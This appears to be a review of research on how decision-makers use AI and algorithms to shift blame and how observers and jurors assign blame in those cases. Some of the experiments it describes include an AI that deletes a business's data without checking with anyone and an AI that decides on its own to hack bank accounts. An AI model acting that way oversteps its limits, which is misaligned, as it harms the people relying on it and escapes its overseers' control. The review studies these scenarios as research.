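A judge can also cite a risk score to defend a decision that the score did not influence. Between July 2022 and July 2023, Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large American criminal courts, along with 46 pretrial officers, prosecutors and public defenders, and watched about 50 hours of hearings in one of the courts. The judges cited risk scores selectively, to justify punitive decisions. This helped them, under public scrutiny, to get through heavy caseloads and to reconcile public safety with their duty to impose the least restrictive conditions.

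If a judge cites the score only when it supports detention, the score changes the judge's explanation but not the outcome. Fairness opinions worked in much the same way for boards that had already agreed a price. Interviews are a good way to uncover this practice, but they cannot show how common it is, and judges may not know what influenced them. Scores probably do more than justify decisions after the fact, since release rates in Kentucky changed within months of the new recommendation.

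Earlier studies cited by Esthappan found that some court staff adjust the inputs until the tool produces the answer they want. Esthappan also cites a national survey in which 63 per cent of judges said they always or often agreed with risk scores, while 79 per cent said their decisions were always or often consistent with the recommendations. Some judges therefore seem to follow recommendations more often than they agree with the scores. They may do this to protect themselves from blame, or because they think the tool is more accurate than they are.

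Judges can also ignore a tool. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 criminal judges and other officials in Pennsylvania and found that judges overwhelmingly disregarded a new risk assessment for sentencing. They called it "useless", "boring" and "a waste of time". Pruss attributes this less to distrust of algorithms than to how the courts worked, including local norms about the reports judges receive before sentencing and changes the state's sentencing commission made to the tool after years of resistance. When nobody expects judges to use a score, they gain little protection from it and risk little by ignoring it.

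### From judges to managers

Some managers, like judges, make one kind of mistake that is more visible than the other. Lenders, as McKay points out, learn only about the mistakes they make by approving someone, and the same is true of hiring managers. An AI system that recommends approval could free them to take risks they privately think are worth taking, as Kentucky's law may have done for judges. One that recommends rejection gives them another reason to reject, which was already the safest choice for them.

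Managers are more like immigration officers than judges because their superiors can overrule them, which suggests that they may defer even more than Kentucky's judges did. But they may also defer less because many of them are responsible for profits or sales, so bad recommendations hurt them more directly than they hurt a bail judge. Managers also have less reason to defer because they can't cite state law to justify following the software, as Kentucky's judges could. If a manager says that the system recommended a supplier, the director is likely to ask why anyone trusted it.

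The bail evidence applies most directly to routine decisions under an official system, such as approving loans or screening job applicants. Kentucky's tool was a fixed list of twelve questions that pretrial officers applied to thousands of similar cases. A manager who asks an AI system whether to enter a new market has no comparable set of cases, and the director may not regard the answer as a recognized recommendation.

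The biggest difference is that the judges and officers did not choose their tools. Kentucky's legislature wrote the recommendation, and ICE's management changed the software its officers used, so the judges and officers could only decide how far to follow the tools they were given. Their behaviour is therefore evidence about the override rule, under which people defer to a system already in place. It does not show that decision-makers would seek out such a system to protect themselves, which the strong form of the claim requires.

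## Experiments on why people hand decisions to AI

In an experiment, unlike in the bail courts, researchers can let people choose whether to make a decision themselves or hand it to an AI system, and can vary what people gain by handing it over. This also lets researchers separate two motives that are easy to confuse, relief from guilt and protection from superiors. A manager who has to dismiss three people may feel less guilty if a system picks the names, even if nobody else ever finds out. Only the second motive, protection, involves making the decision more defensible, since the manager is expecting the director to be more lenient because a system picked the names.

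Either motive could lead a manager to accept a poor system, since the handover rule works the same way whether an error brings the manager blame or regret. But a manager can feel relief without anyone watching, so any system they trust should provide it. Protection requires a system that the director accepts, and it matters more when the director is watching closely. Most experiments on handing decisions to AI test for relief.

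### Handing a decision to another person

The standard experiment on delegating to avoid blame is *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012). Students in Zurich played in groups of four for 20 points, worth about $2.40 each. One student, the dictator, could give everyone 5 points, or keep 9, give 9 to a second player, and give 1 to each of the other two, the receivers. The dictator could also leave the choice to the second player, who would gain just as much from the unfair split. In some sessions, one of the receivers could then pay a point to take up to seven points away from the others.

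When the receivers could punish, 56 per cent of dictators delegated, compared with 17 per cent when nobody could. Dictators who chose the unfair split themselves lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment, while those who delegated lost only 1.31 when the second player chose it. When students played ten rounds, delegation rose from 53 per cent in the first five to 66 per cent in the last five, so they seem to have learned that delegating left them better off. The dictators who delegated when nobody could punish gave up control for no financial gain. They may have wanted relief from the decision, but there were only six of them.

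In another version, dictators could delegate only to a computerized die, which had a 40 per cent chance of choosing the unfair split. Dictators lost 2.98 points if the die chose the unfair split, against 4.64 if they chose it themselves. The die gave some protection, though less than a person did, and 39 per cent of dictators used it. In a follow-up, *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, Oexl (2013) found that dictators could shift blame even to someone whose only options were unfair. However, receivers did not punish the intermediary more if the intermediary could only start a random draw. People may shift blame only onto something that appears to make a choice. An AI system has no more at stake than a die, but it appears to weigh options as a person does.

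Steffel, Williams and Perrmann-Graham (2016) came closer to separating the two motives. Participants imagined booking a hotel for a business trip and could leave the choice to an office manager. According to Northeastern University's *New research explores why people ‘pass the buck’*, they were more likely to do so when the trip was their boss's than when it was their own, especially if the only hotels available had two stars. In another experiment with unappealing hotels, the researchers told some participants that the boss would know who had chosen and others that the boss would not. People delegated more often if the boss would know, which is consistent with wanting protection. But even when the boss would not know, they delegated more often than when booking for themselves, which suggests that they also wanted relief.

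These participants cared more about the delegate's standing than about expertise. According to the World Economic Forum's *With great power, comes great responsibility* (2016), they would delegate to someone who knew nothing about the subject, but were less willing if they would remain officially responsible or if the delegate ranked below them. Steffel and Williams, in *Delegating Decisions*, found the same indifference to expertise in eight experiments on consumer choices. People delegated because they expected to regret choosing wrongly, while expecting to be disappointed with the result did not directly lead them to delegate.

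An AI system has no rank and cannot take official responsibility. If people treat it as they treat colleagues, a manager who fears blame should find it a poor delegate, however accurate it is.

### A donation that an AI could decide

Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, asked 5,639 people to make a moral choice between two charities or delegate it. By default, the researchers would donate $5 to the Against Malaria Foundation, enough for one child's mosquito net. Participants could switch to a $7 donation to Helen Keller International, enough to provide vitamin A for seven children. Some could delegate to an AI and others to another participant, and nobody who delegated would learn which charity received the money. In the versions with real consequences, the researchers carried out about one decision in ten.

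In the first study, with 800 participants who were mostly students in Karlsruhe, 17 per cent delegated when the delegate was an AI and 6.75 per cent when it was a person. In the second, with representative German and American samples, the figures were 27.8 and 18.3 per cent. The preference for AI did not differ measurably by country, age, gender or ethnicity. To check whether people were simply reluctant to burden a stranger, Hüholt and Szech ran a smaller experiment in which they told some participants that the other person had already decided and had nothing more to do. This made almost no difference.

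This result is surprising because people usually say they do not want machines to make moral decisions. But the human delegate was an unattractive alternative because it was a randomly drawn stranger with no expertise or authority, whereas a manager who wants to pass on a decision can usually find a consultant or a committee.

To test whether people were escaping responsibility, Hüholt and Szech told about half of the participants in the second study that the decision was hypothetical. If delegation relieves guilt, it should be more attractive when real children are affected. Delegation to the AI was 29.7 per cent with real consequences and 25.9 per cent with hypothetical ones, while delegation to a person was 15.9 per cent and 20.7 per cent. The gap between the two therefore grew from about 5 percentage points to about 14 when the consequences were real, but more than half of that growth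 came from people being less willing to delegate to a stranger. Hüholt and Szech suggest that participants felt they should make the decision themselves if a human was going to make it. That sense of duty might explain why they avoided the stranger, but only the smaller rise of about 4 points in delegation to the AI supports the idea that people are drawn to AI as a way of escaping guilt.

Making the decision unpleasant in another way had no effect on delegation to AI. In the first study, half of the participants had to choose which of two donations the researchers would destroy. Of these participants, 16.2 per cent handed the choice to the AI, compared with 17.7 per cent when the choice was which donation to make, although the two-star hotel results had suggested that more people would delegate the unpleasant choice.

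After deciding, participants in the second study rated how well an AI could make such decisions on a five-point scale. Among those who could delegate to an AI, the average rating was 2.63 when the decision was hypothetical and 2.81 when it was real. Among those who could delegate only to a person, it was 2.47 in both cases. The researchers had assigned people to these groups at random, so the groups should have started with similar opinions of AI. Hüholt and Szech conclude that people persuaded themselves to think more highly of AI when doing so would help them justify handing over a difficult choice.

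That explanation fits the pattern, but the increase was small, and even the higher average was below the midpoint of the scale. If people were justifying delegation to themselves, the most useful belief would be that the AI could choose between the two donations better than they could. Across all participants, real consequences had the weakest effect on agreement with that statement and the strongest effect on agreement that AI can make good moral decisions in general.

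### "Better decision" as the stated reason

In the first study, 44 per cent of the people who delegated to the AI wrote that it would make a better decision, and 19 per cent that they wanted to hand over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, 4 per cent expected a better decision and 44 per cent wanted to hand over responsibility.

Sixty-eight participants delegated to the AI and 27 to a stranger, so these percentages amount to about 13 and 12 people who mentioned wanting relief from responsibility. The number who expected a better decision differed much more, at 30 with the AI and one with the stranger. If these answers are taken at face value, the extra delegation to AI came mostly from people who thought it would choose well.

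Hüholt and Szech question the answers, pointing out that participants knew nothing about how the AI worked and comparing its role to that of a "magic wizard". The AI was a neural network trained on the choices of participants who had decided for themselves, so it imitated the same kind of people as the stranger, whom far fewer participants chose. There was no good reason to expect better decisions from it. But participants did not know this, and someone who had found AI useful for other things could sincerely have expected it to do well here too.

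In the second study, participants picked their reasons from a list. Those who could delegate to AI again picked "better decision" more often, especially when the consequences were real. They picked the wish to hand over responsibility about as often as those who delegated to a person. Both groups picked this reason more often when the decision was hypothetical, perhaps because it is easier to admit to avoiding responsibility when nothing is at stake. If so, people understate this wish when the consequences are real.

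When a manager defends handing a decision to an AI by saying "the system is more accurate," it can be hard to tell whether they believe it or have simply found the explanation that reflects best on them. They couldn't give that explanation if they had handed the decision to a stranger. But participants in these experiments had no superior to convince, so if the explanation was an excuse, they were mainly making it to themselves.

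### Relief in selfish decisions and layoffs

Some people will also spend extra time to involve an AI. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman gave each participant $10 to divide with a recipient. Participants could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a code needed for payment. Using ChatGPT made the experiment take much longer, but about 35 per cent chose it, and those who did gave away significantly less money.

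The smaller transfers alone do not show that involving ChatGPT made people more selfish, because people who planned to keep more might also have been more willing to use it. Two other findings support the idea of relief. Participants with a generous disposition, who presumably feel worse about keeping the money, were more likely to involve ChatGPT than selfish ones. Participants who thought ChatGPT bore more of the responsibility were also more likely to involve it. They are unlikely to have used it for accuracy, because dividing $10 between oneself and somebody else has no correct answer.

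*Decoding decision delegation to artificial intelligence* (Freisinger and Schneider, 2024), as summarized by Hüholt and Szech, used interviews and a fictional layoff decision, which is closer to what managers do. In the interviews, the main motive for delegating was to lighten the burden of responsibility, which supports relief as a reason for handing decisions to AI. The study also found that people deciding on their own behalf were keener to delegate to AI than people deciding on behalf of somebody else. This comparison gives no sign that people were seeking protection from blame. People who act for somebody else would normally have to answer to that person, so one might expect them to be the keener group if protection were the main attraction of AI. But they also have a duty to that person, which could make handing the decision to a machine feel improper.

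### A bad forecast and an excuse for keeping it

*Managerial advice-taking* (Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch, 2024) is the experiment that comes closest to testing protection from superiors. Its 143 participants were real managers from Germany, Austria and Switzerland with budgets and subordinates. Each played the head of a business and decided how many walking aids it should produce. An adviser, described as either a marketing expert or an AI, recommended a number, which the manager could change. The business earned €10 for each walking aid it sold and lost €50 for each one it produced above or below demand. Managers received €1.25 plus a tiny share of the profit.

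Aschauer and colleagues gave managers a deliberately bad recommended sales forecast. They calculated it with a formula that lags behind rising sales, and sales were rising. The managers could see the problem from five years of past sales and forecasts. They also knew that if they missed actual sales by more than 10 per cent, the board would question their competence and demand a written justification of at least 200 characters. But some managers would not have to justify anything if they left the recommendation unchanged, however wrong it proved to be.

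A manager who cared only about accuracy would have ignored the excuse and corrected the forecast. With a human adviser, managers without an excuse changed the recommendation by 5.1 per cent on average, while those with one changed it by only 2.8 per cent. Their forecast errors were 17.0 per cent without an excuse and 18.4 per cent with one. With an AI adviser, the excuse did not reduce corrections. Managers changed the recommendation by 5.2 per cent without an excuse and 6.0 per cent with one, and their errors were 17.0 per cent in both cases.

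Aschauer and colleagues argue that managers expected superiors to hold a human adviser responsible more readily than an AI. But the excuse was the same for both advisers. Managers who left the AI's forecast unchanged were just as safe from having to justify it as those who left the expert's unchanged, whatever the board thought of machines. The managers seem to have understood this, since with either adviser, those with an excuse felt less responsible for the forecast than those without one. Yet they still corrected the AI's forecast. They may have been applying habits from their own workplaces, where no rule guarantees that a superior will accept reliance on an AI as an excuse.

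The difference between human and AI advisers may also be due to chance. Its p-value was 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance. Among managers with an excuse, only 23 had a human adviser and 33 had an AI adviser, compared with 43 and 44 among those without one. Aschauer and colleagues started with 225 managers and removed those who failed comprehension questions, so the groups with an excuse may be smaller because more people misunderstood the rule. If so, the managers who remained in these groups may have differed from those in the other groups from the start.

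Managers did use the excuse somewhat more when they regarded the AI as socially competent. Those who rated it below the median changed its forecast by 6.9 per cent, and those who rated it above the median by 4.5 per cent. The evidence is again weak (p = 0.071), and each half contained only about 16 managers. "Social competence" here meant how comfortable the managers felt about interacting with the adviser, which they reported after making their forecasts. They only read a description of a narrow forecasting program and never interacted with an AI, so the experiment cannot show how they would treat a system that talks and gives fluent reasons for its advice.

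Aschauer and colleagues cite two older studies in which expecting to justify a decision did lead people to rely on machines. Stout and colleagues (2014) found that people who expected to justify their travel arrangements preferred to delegate them to automated software. Fildes and Goodwin (2007) found that forecasters adjusted forecasts less often, and by less, if they had to explain each adjustment in writing. Almog's freelance image workers reacted to scrutiny in the opposite way, perhaps because, unlike people booking travel, they had a skill to prove.

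### When managers feel more responsible with an algorithm

Experiments on recruitment decisions also suggest that AI relieves managers of less responsibility than a human expert does. *Me and the Other. Why we can't blame the algorithm?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, describes three experiments in which more than 400 managers had to decide whether to use sensitive personal information about candidates to recruit more effectively. Managers took more responsibility for a possible ethical violation when an algorithm recommended using the information than when the human resources department did. In scenarios without an ethical violation, it made no difference who gave the advice.

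This seems to contradict the donation experiments, but the human alternatives were different. In Poznań, the alternative was a department of specialists whose job is to know what a company may ask of candidates. In Aschauer and colleagues' experiment, it was a marketing expert. Hüholt and Szech compared the AI with a random participant. When handing over a difficult decision, people may prefer AI to a stranger but prefer a colleague with recognized authority to AI. This would fit the finding that people look for delegates who can take responsibility. If so, AI should be most tempting to managers who have nobody suitable to ask or cannot afford to hire anyone.

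The tasks also differed. The Poznań managers received advice from an algorithm but still had to decide, while participants in the donation experiments could leave the whole decision to the AI. No experiment has directly compared getting advice with handing over the whole decision. If handing it over brings more relief, a manager who wants to feel less responsible has reason to prefer a system that acts without asking for approval.

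### AI systems on the organization chart

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and 23 per cent said that their company listed AI agents on its organization or workflow charts. Such an agent can have a name, a job description and performance reviews. Dismissing the agent would not punish it, but the company has at least said that some of the work belongs to it.

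About a week after the survey, the researchers invited the managers back to review five documents containing deliberate errors. They had 20 minutes to find as many as they could. Managers in the same field reviewed the same documents, but some read that they had used an AI tool to draft them, others that their AI employee, ALEX-3, had written them, and others that a human employee, Alex, had. The analysis covers 813 managers.

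Across all the managers, calling the AI an employee had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. Effects appeared only among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their charts. In this group, managers who thought they were using an AI tool found about 37 per cent of the errors. The share was about 7 percentage points lower among those who thought they were checking an AI employee's work, and their score on a combined measure of accuracy, which also counts false alarms, was 16 per cent lower.

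The label also changed how these managers assigned responsibility for the documents. Managers in the tool group assigned 51 per cent to themselves and 19 per cent to the AI. Those with an AI employee assigned about 9 points less to themselves and 8 points more to the AI. Accuracy did not drop similarly with a human employee, so the managers were not simply relaxing because a subordinate had done the work.

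Some accounts of the study for managers omit how limited these effects were. *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, by Krass, explains that they appeared only among managers with AI on their organization charts. A summary of *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, reports that managers in a study of more than 1,200 found 18 per cent fewer errors, but does not mention this group. If the group made up the same share of the experiment as of the survey, it had fewer than 200 members, or roughly 60 for each description of the author. The shifts in accountability also met only a lenient standard of statistical significance.

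The descriptions given to finance managers differed in more than the label. The managers read that they had "recently started using" the AI tool, but that ALEX-3 had joined the team six months earlier. People might check a new tool more carefully than a colleague who joined six months ago. The difference in wording does not explain why only managers with AI on their charts reacted, but those managers also differed from the rest. For example, they more often worked for very large companies and held less senior positions. Wiles and colleagues tested whether company size, industry or the managers' own use of AI explained the pattern, and found that none did.

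Managers in this group were also about 22 percentage points more likely, from a base of 50 per cent, to ask for another reviewer when the author was an AI employee. They could have been trying to shift blame, but some may have known that they had checked carelessly and sensibly asked for help. Managers earned money by asking for another review if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and lost money if they had caught most of them. Their requests matched their actual performance better with the AI employee than with the tool.

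One manager told the researchers that when the AI makes a mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". Another, quoted by Krass, works with an agent called Kevin, and people there respond to errors by asking why Kevin made a mistake. If superiors at such companies accept that answer, a place on the organization chart may give an AI some of the standing that participants in the hotel experiments wanted in a delegate, and so some power to protect the manager. But the reviewers in this experiment had no superior judging them, and they were asked whom they themselves held accountable. Their answers could reflect relief as easily as a wish for protection from blame. To tell which, researchers would have to vary whether a manager's boss learns who approved the documents, as Steffel and colleagues did with the hotel booking.

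## Experiments on who gets blamed when a machine was involved

Handing a decision to an AI system protects a manager only if the audience then blames the manager less for an error. The invoice example used invented numbers for this reduction in blame and for the penalty for overriding the system. Experiments with observers and mock jurors provide real measurements. Using a machine reduces the blame a person receives in some experiments and increases it in others. Much of this apparent conflict comes from what each experiment compares the machine with. A person who relied on an AI may look less blameworthy than one who decided alone, but more blameworthy than one who relied on a colleague.

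### Leaving the whole decision to a machine

In *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022), 149 participants at a German university solved ten picture puzzles. Each then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's bonus. For about half, the delegate was another person, and for the rest it was an algorithm that made mistakes as often as the people in the room. The other participant got the bonus only if one randomly picked answer was correct.

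Participants also judged whoever had made this choice on their behalf by adding or taking away up to €4. They set the amounts in advance for success and for failure, with and without a delegate. In the machine group, people who failed through their own answer got €0.85 on average, while those who failed through the machine got €1.30. Delegating to a person brought no such benefit (€0.83 against €0.73, a difference that could easily be chance).

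On average, the evaluators gave money even after a failure, so people who used the machine got a larger reward, not a smaller fine. The result is still usually cited as evidence that machines help people escape punishment. People who used the machine got €0.44 more than the others after a failure and €0.32 more after a success. The difference after a success was not statistically significant, but it leaves open the possibility that evaluators approved of using the machine whatever the outcome. Feier and colleagues also tested the machine and the human delegate separately, without checking whether the machine's advantage was significantly larger than the human delegate's.

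Delegating to a person did reduce punishment in Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, where the delegate had deliberately chosen an unfair split. Here the delegate had only got a puzzle wrong, and an honest mistake may give people little reason to shift their anger from the delegator to the delegate.

The machine's effect is better established for discrimination, a wrong for which motives matter a great deal. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues ran eight studies, mostly about companies whose hiring process disadvantaged women. In some versions a human resources specialist had rated the applicants, and in others an algorithm had, as in a real case at Amazon. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm had done the rating, and less likely to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable. Bigman and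 colleagues argue that this is because people rarely see an algorithm as motivated by prejudice. Outrage rose again if the programmers were men at a company known for sexism. Companies also got less praise when an algorithm had reduced gender inequality than when their staff had, so a manager who gains protection this way may give up some credit.

Auditors face similar suspicion about their motives, because the companies they check are also their customers. Libby and Witz (2024) ran two experiments, reported in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the effect of independence conflicts*, that varied whether a human auditor or an AI had carried out the checks and whether the audit firm had been careful to appear independent of its client. An apparent conflict of interest affected jurors' view of the firm's liability less when an AI had done the work, because jurors still saw the audit as objective.

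Libby and Witz, in *Artificial Intelligence in Auditing*, describe this as a possible answer to an old dilemma for audit firms, which want good relations with their clients but also want to be seen as unbiased. Using AI does not change the firm's relationship with its client, though, and the experiments tested how jurors see an audit, not whether it finds more errors. They also compared AI with human auditors, so they do not show how jurors would treat an auditor who followed or overrode an AI's warning. An AI that removes the suspicion of bias might do little for an auditor whom jurors consider careless.

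### Working alongside a machine

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found what looks like the opposite effect in four experiments with 1,801 people. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loan applications with either an AI system or a colleague. An internal investigation found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or falsifying their financial details. Nothing in the story indicated which of them had caused it. Participants divided responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100 and gave the employee 7 to 14 points more if the partner was an AI. The gap was about as large for a filing error that made another team work overtime as for falsified records.

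Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the gap to autonomy. Participants saw the AI as less free to choose than a human colleague, and those who saw the employee as the freer partner also held the employee more responsible. Perceived autonomy statistically accounts for a little under half of the gap. But participants rated autonomy only after they had assigned responsibility, so some may have chosen ratings that justified their earlier answer. How much of a mind participants attributed to the AI did not help explain the gap.

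These experiments compare an AI partner with a human one, but a manager considering an AI may have no human partner. In one experiment, observers gave an employee called Jo 55 points of blame when Jo worked with a colleague and 64 when Jo worked with an AI. The other 36 points went to the AI, whereas nobody else on the team could have received any if Jo had processed the loans alone. Feier and colleagues cite similar earlier work by Shank and colleagues, in which observers faulted people who monitored an AI less than people who worked without one. Working with an AI may therefore offer less protection than working with a colleague, but more than working alone. However, Nyilasy and colleagues' scale required participants to divide a fixed total, so it cannot show whether they were angrier overall when an AI was involved.

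In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, and that this protects the technology and the company behind it. She calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A clerk who has ten seconds to approve each of an AI's decisions, and who loses the job when one goes wrong, would be an example.

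The bank experiments fit this idea only in part. Participants put more blame on the human without evidence that the human was at fault. But they were not told that the employee lacked control, and they may have reasonably guessed that a bank would put its employee in charge of the software. To show a crumple zone, researchers would have to tell participants that the human could not have stopped the error and find that they still blamed the human.

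### Following advice and overriding it

Many managers get a recommendation from a system and make the final decision themselves. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, tested how others treat people in this position. Decision-makers could keep 100 points, worth £4, or keep 60 and give 40 to a scheme that offsets carbon emissions. Some first read advice for one option or the other, written by GPT-4 or by a person. A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged the choices. Each could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and every point spent took three from the decision-maker.

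Evaluators spent 5.41 points on average to punish a selfish choice made without advice. They spent only 4.34 if the advice had recommended the selfish choice, but 6.12 if the decision-maker had ignored advice to be generous. Even decision-makers who gave to charity lost slightly more if they had read advice to be selfish than if they had received no advice.

Whether a person or an AI had written the advice made no difference to the punishment (4.35 points against 4.33 after selfish advice). Yet the same evaluators rated selfish decision-makers as more responsible if they had followed an AI's advice than if they had followed a person's. Nyilasy and colleagues collected only ratings of this kind. If responsibility ratings and punishment also differ in this way in banks, an employee who worked with an AI might be seen as more responsible than one who worked with a colleague, but be punished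 no more.

The best evidence on professionals comes from an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. In one case, involving a stroke patient with a brain bleed, just over 56 per cent sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI, 50 per cent when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three quarters when the AI had found it but the radiologist had disagreed.

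With fewer than 300 people in each condition, the drop from 56 to 50 per cent could be chance, but the rise to nearly three quarters is much less likely to be. The study therefore gives good evidence that overriding a correct AI makes a professional look worse, but only weak evidence that agreeing with a mistaken one makes them look better.

These results can replace the invented numbers in the invoice example if blame for an error made without aid is set at 100 units. For the radiologist, blame here means the chance of losing in court.

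| | Blame after following | Blame after overriding | Certainty needed to override | Highest acceptable error rate, relative to one's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice example | 60 | 150 | 71% | 1.67 times |
| Leib and colleagues | 80 | 113 | 59% | 1.25 times |
| Bernstein's brain-bleed case, from Brown University | 89 | about 130 | about 60% | 1.12 times |

A decision-maker who cared only about blame would still defer too much to the machine in both experiments, but less than the invoice manager does. Someone who errs in 9 per cent of cases would hand over to a system that errs in up to about 10 or 11 per cent, compared with 15 per cent in the invoice example. This leaves a little room for the strong form of the claim, that people adopt a system only because it is defensible. The calculation assumes that an audience treats an honest mistake as Leib and colleagues' evaluators treated selfishness,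 and that the radiologist's six-point advantage is real.

Jurors were more lenient when they were told how often the AI was wrong. Among those who read that the AI had also missed the bleed, a third sided with the patient if they were given its false omission rate (the share of its "all clear" results that are mistaken), compared with half if they were not. That third is about 40 per cent lower than the 56 per cent who sided with the patient when there was no AI, a reduction as large as the one in the invoice example. Perhaps jurors think a bleed was harder to spot if a system with a known record also missed it. Bernstein thinks that people otherwise tend to treat AI as magic, and that those who know it makes mistakes have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it. A professional who wants protection may therefore be better off with a system that has published error rates than with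 one that has a reputation for perfection.

A radiologist can also reduce the legal risk of overriding an AI by forming an opinion before seeing its result. In a follow-up with 282 mock jurors, the AI again flagged the scan correctly and the radiologist again saw no bleed. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 74.7 per cent of jurors sided with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, but only 52.9 per cent did if the radiologist had read it both before and after. The second figure is close to the 56 per cent for a radiologist without AI in the earlier study, so reading twice removed roughly all of the extra blame for disagreeing with the AI. The jurors may have valued the independent first opinion, or they may just have thought two readings showed more care than one.

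Reading every scan twice takes time, but without the second reading, a radiologist's safest response to an AI's warning is to agree. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Bernstein's co-author Grayson Baird says that disagreeing is too risky for radiologists and that patients face needless tests, treatment and anxiety as a result. This is consistent with the malpractice pressure that McLaughlin and Spiess described, though the lawsuits in these experiments were all about missed abnormalities, not needless tests.

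Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes an experiment by researchers at Georgetown University and ETH Zurich. They gave 2,000 American adults a case in which an AI recommended either standard or unusual care and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. Participants judged doctors less liable if they had given standard care, and also less liable if they had followed the AI. But according to Ross, the AI gave no protection to a doctor who rejected its unusual advice and gave standard care. A doctor who follows a recommendation that matches normal practice is thus protected in both ways, as one would expect if the recommendation works as a convention. When the AI recommends unusual care, the doctor can have only one of the two protections.

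Public officials may be different. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-Makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) ran survey experiments on representative American samples about judges who received advice from an algorithm. They found no general change in how much people blamed the judge, whether or not the judge had agreed with the algorithm. Perhaps people expect judges to use their own judgment whatever the software recommends. The finding makes blame a weaker explanation for the behaviour of Kentucky's bail judges, although those judges had the legislature's backing and may have feared a public reaction that would not have come.

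### Who could have prevented the harm

Blame also depends on who had a real choice. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which one party told another to make money, and the second decided on its own to hack into bank accounts. Participants blamed whoever did the hacking more, whether that was the human or the AI. A manager who gives an AI agent a goal and lets it choose the method may therefore be blamed less than one who approves each step. Nyilasy and colleagues likewise suggest that their effect could reverse if people thought the AI had broad authority, or if rules left the human little discretion. That would also fit the result of Feier and colleagues, whose participants had no influence over the answer once they delegated.

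Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, had 199 Americans act as mock jurors. Each judged two of four cases in which a generative AI system had contributed to an accidental harm. In one, an editor put an author's manuscript into an AI system and the manuscript's contents leaked. In another, an AI system deleted a business's data. The jurors answered questions about whether each person or company involved had a duty to prevent the harm and could have done so, then divided the fault by percentage.

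The jurors' percentages mostly followed those answers. When two parties had both contributed to the harm by accident, the one with more of the duty and ability to prevent it got at least as much fault in 84 per cent of comparisons, against 58 per cent if each juror's percentages had been shuffled at random. This is close to Davies's law that people are accountable to the extent that they can change a decision. It also suggests how a crumple zone could arise without anyone meaning to be unfair. A person who signs off on an AI's decisions has, on paper, both the duty and the ability to stop them. Jurors who see only the signature will assign fault on that basis, even if the person had no time to check the decisions.

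The jurors could assign fault to the AI system itself, and 36 per cent did so in at least one case. One juror gave the AI most of the blame for the lost data because "it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first". Others thought the system could do only what the company behind it allowed. Jurors who saw the AI systems they used every day as more human-like were hardly more likely to blame the AI in these cases.

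Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI (73 per cent), the jurors moved at least part of its share to the person who had used the system or to the victim. The user's share rose in 48 of them. One might have expected the AI's share to go to the company that provided the system, as an employee's fault generally goes to the employer.

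Some of this is only arithmetic. Suppose a juror gives 10 per cent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. If the juror removes the AI and scales up the other shares in proportion, they become about 12, 47 and 41 per cent. The user and the victim now have larger shares, although the juror's view of them relative to the company has not changed. Nguyen and colleagues found that 27 per cent of the judgments went beyond such scaling. One juror who started with these numbers ended with 25 per cent for the victim, 30 for the company and 45 for the user, so the company's share fell when the AI was removed.

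A manager who uses an AI system is in the position of the user in these cases. While people are only discussing what went wrong, the system may attract some of the blame. Once somebody has to pay damages or face discipline, those assigning blame must choose among people and companies, and some of it returns to the manager. The other experiments did not include this step. For example, observers in Nyilasy and colleagues' studies could assign 36 points of blame to an AI that nobody can sue or dismiss.

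A simpler machine may not attract blame. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy compared warning systems in cars and found that people divided responsibility between the driver and the system if it used AI, but not if it was purely mechanical. People did this even though they regarded both systems as mere tools. A checklist like Kentucky's might be more like the mechanical system. If so, it protects the judge because a legislature endorsed it, whereas people can also blame an AI system itself.

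### Judging oneself and judging others

The person who used the AI may see the blame differently from the audience. In three experiments with 1,259 people, reported in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (Dong and Bocian, 2023), participants judged themselves more leniently than others for the same harm when an AI was involved. In one experiment, they imagined that either they or somebody called Alex had set a Tesla to its "Assertive" driving mode and that the car had hit a pedestrian. They rated themselves −32.6 and Alex −36.0 on a scale from −50 (harshest) to 50 (most favourable). They also thought the car was more capable of acting for itself when it was their own (3.9 against 3.5 on a seven-point scale). In another experiment, an AI advised people on how to divide money, and participants held the AI more responsible when they were judging themselves than when they were judging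 someone else.

The differences are small, but a manager who sincerely feels that the system was mostly at fault may wrongly expect the director to agree, and may rely on an excuse that the director does not accept.

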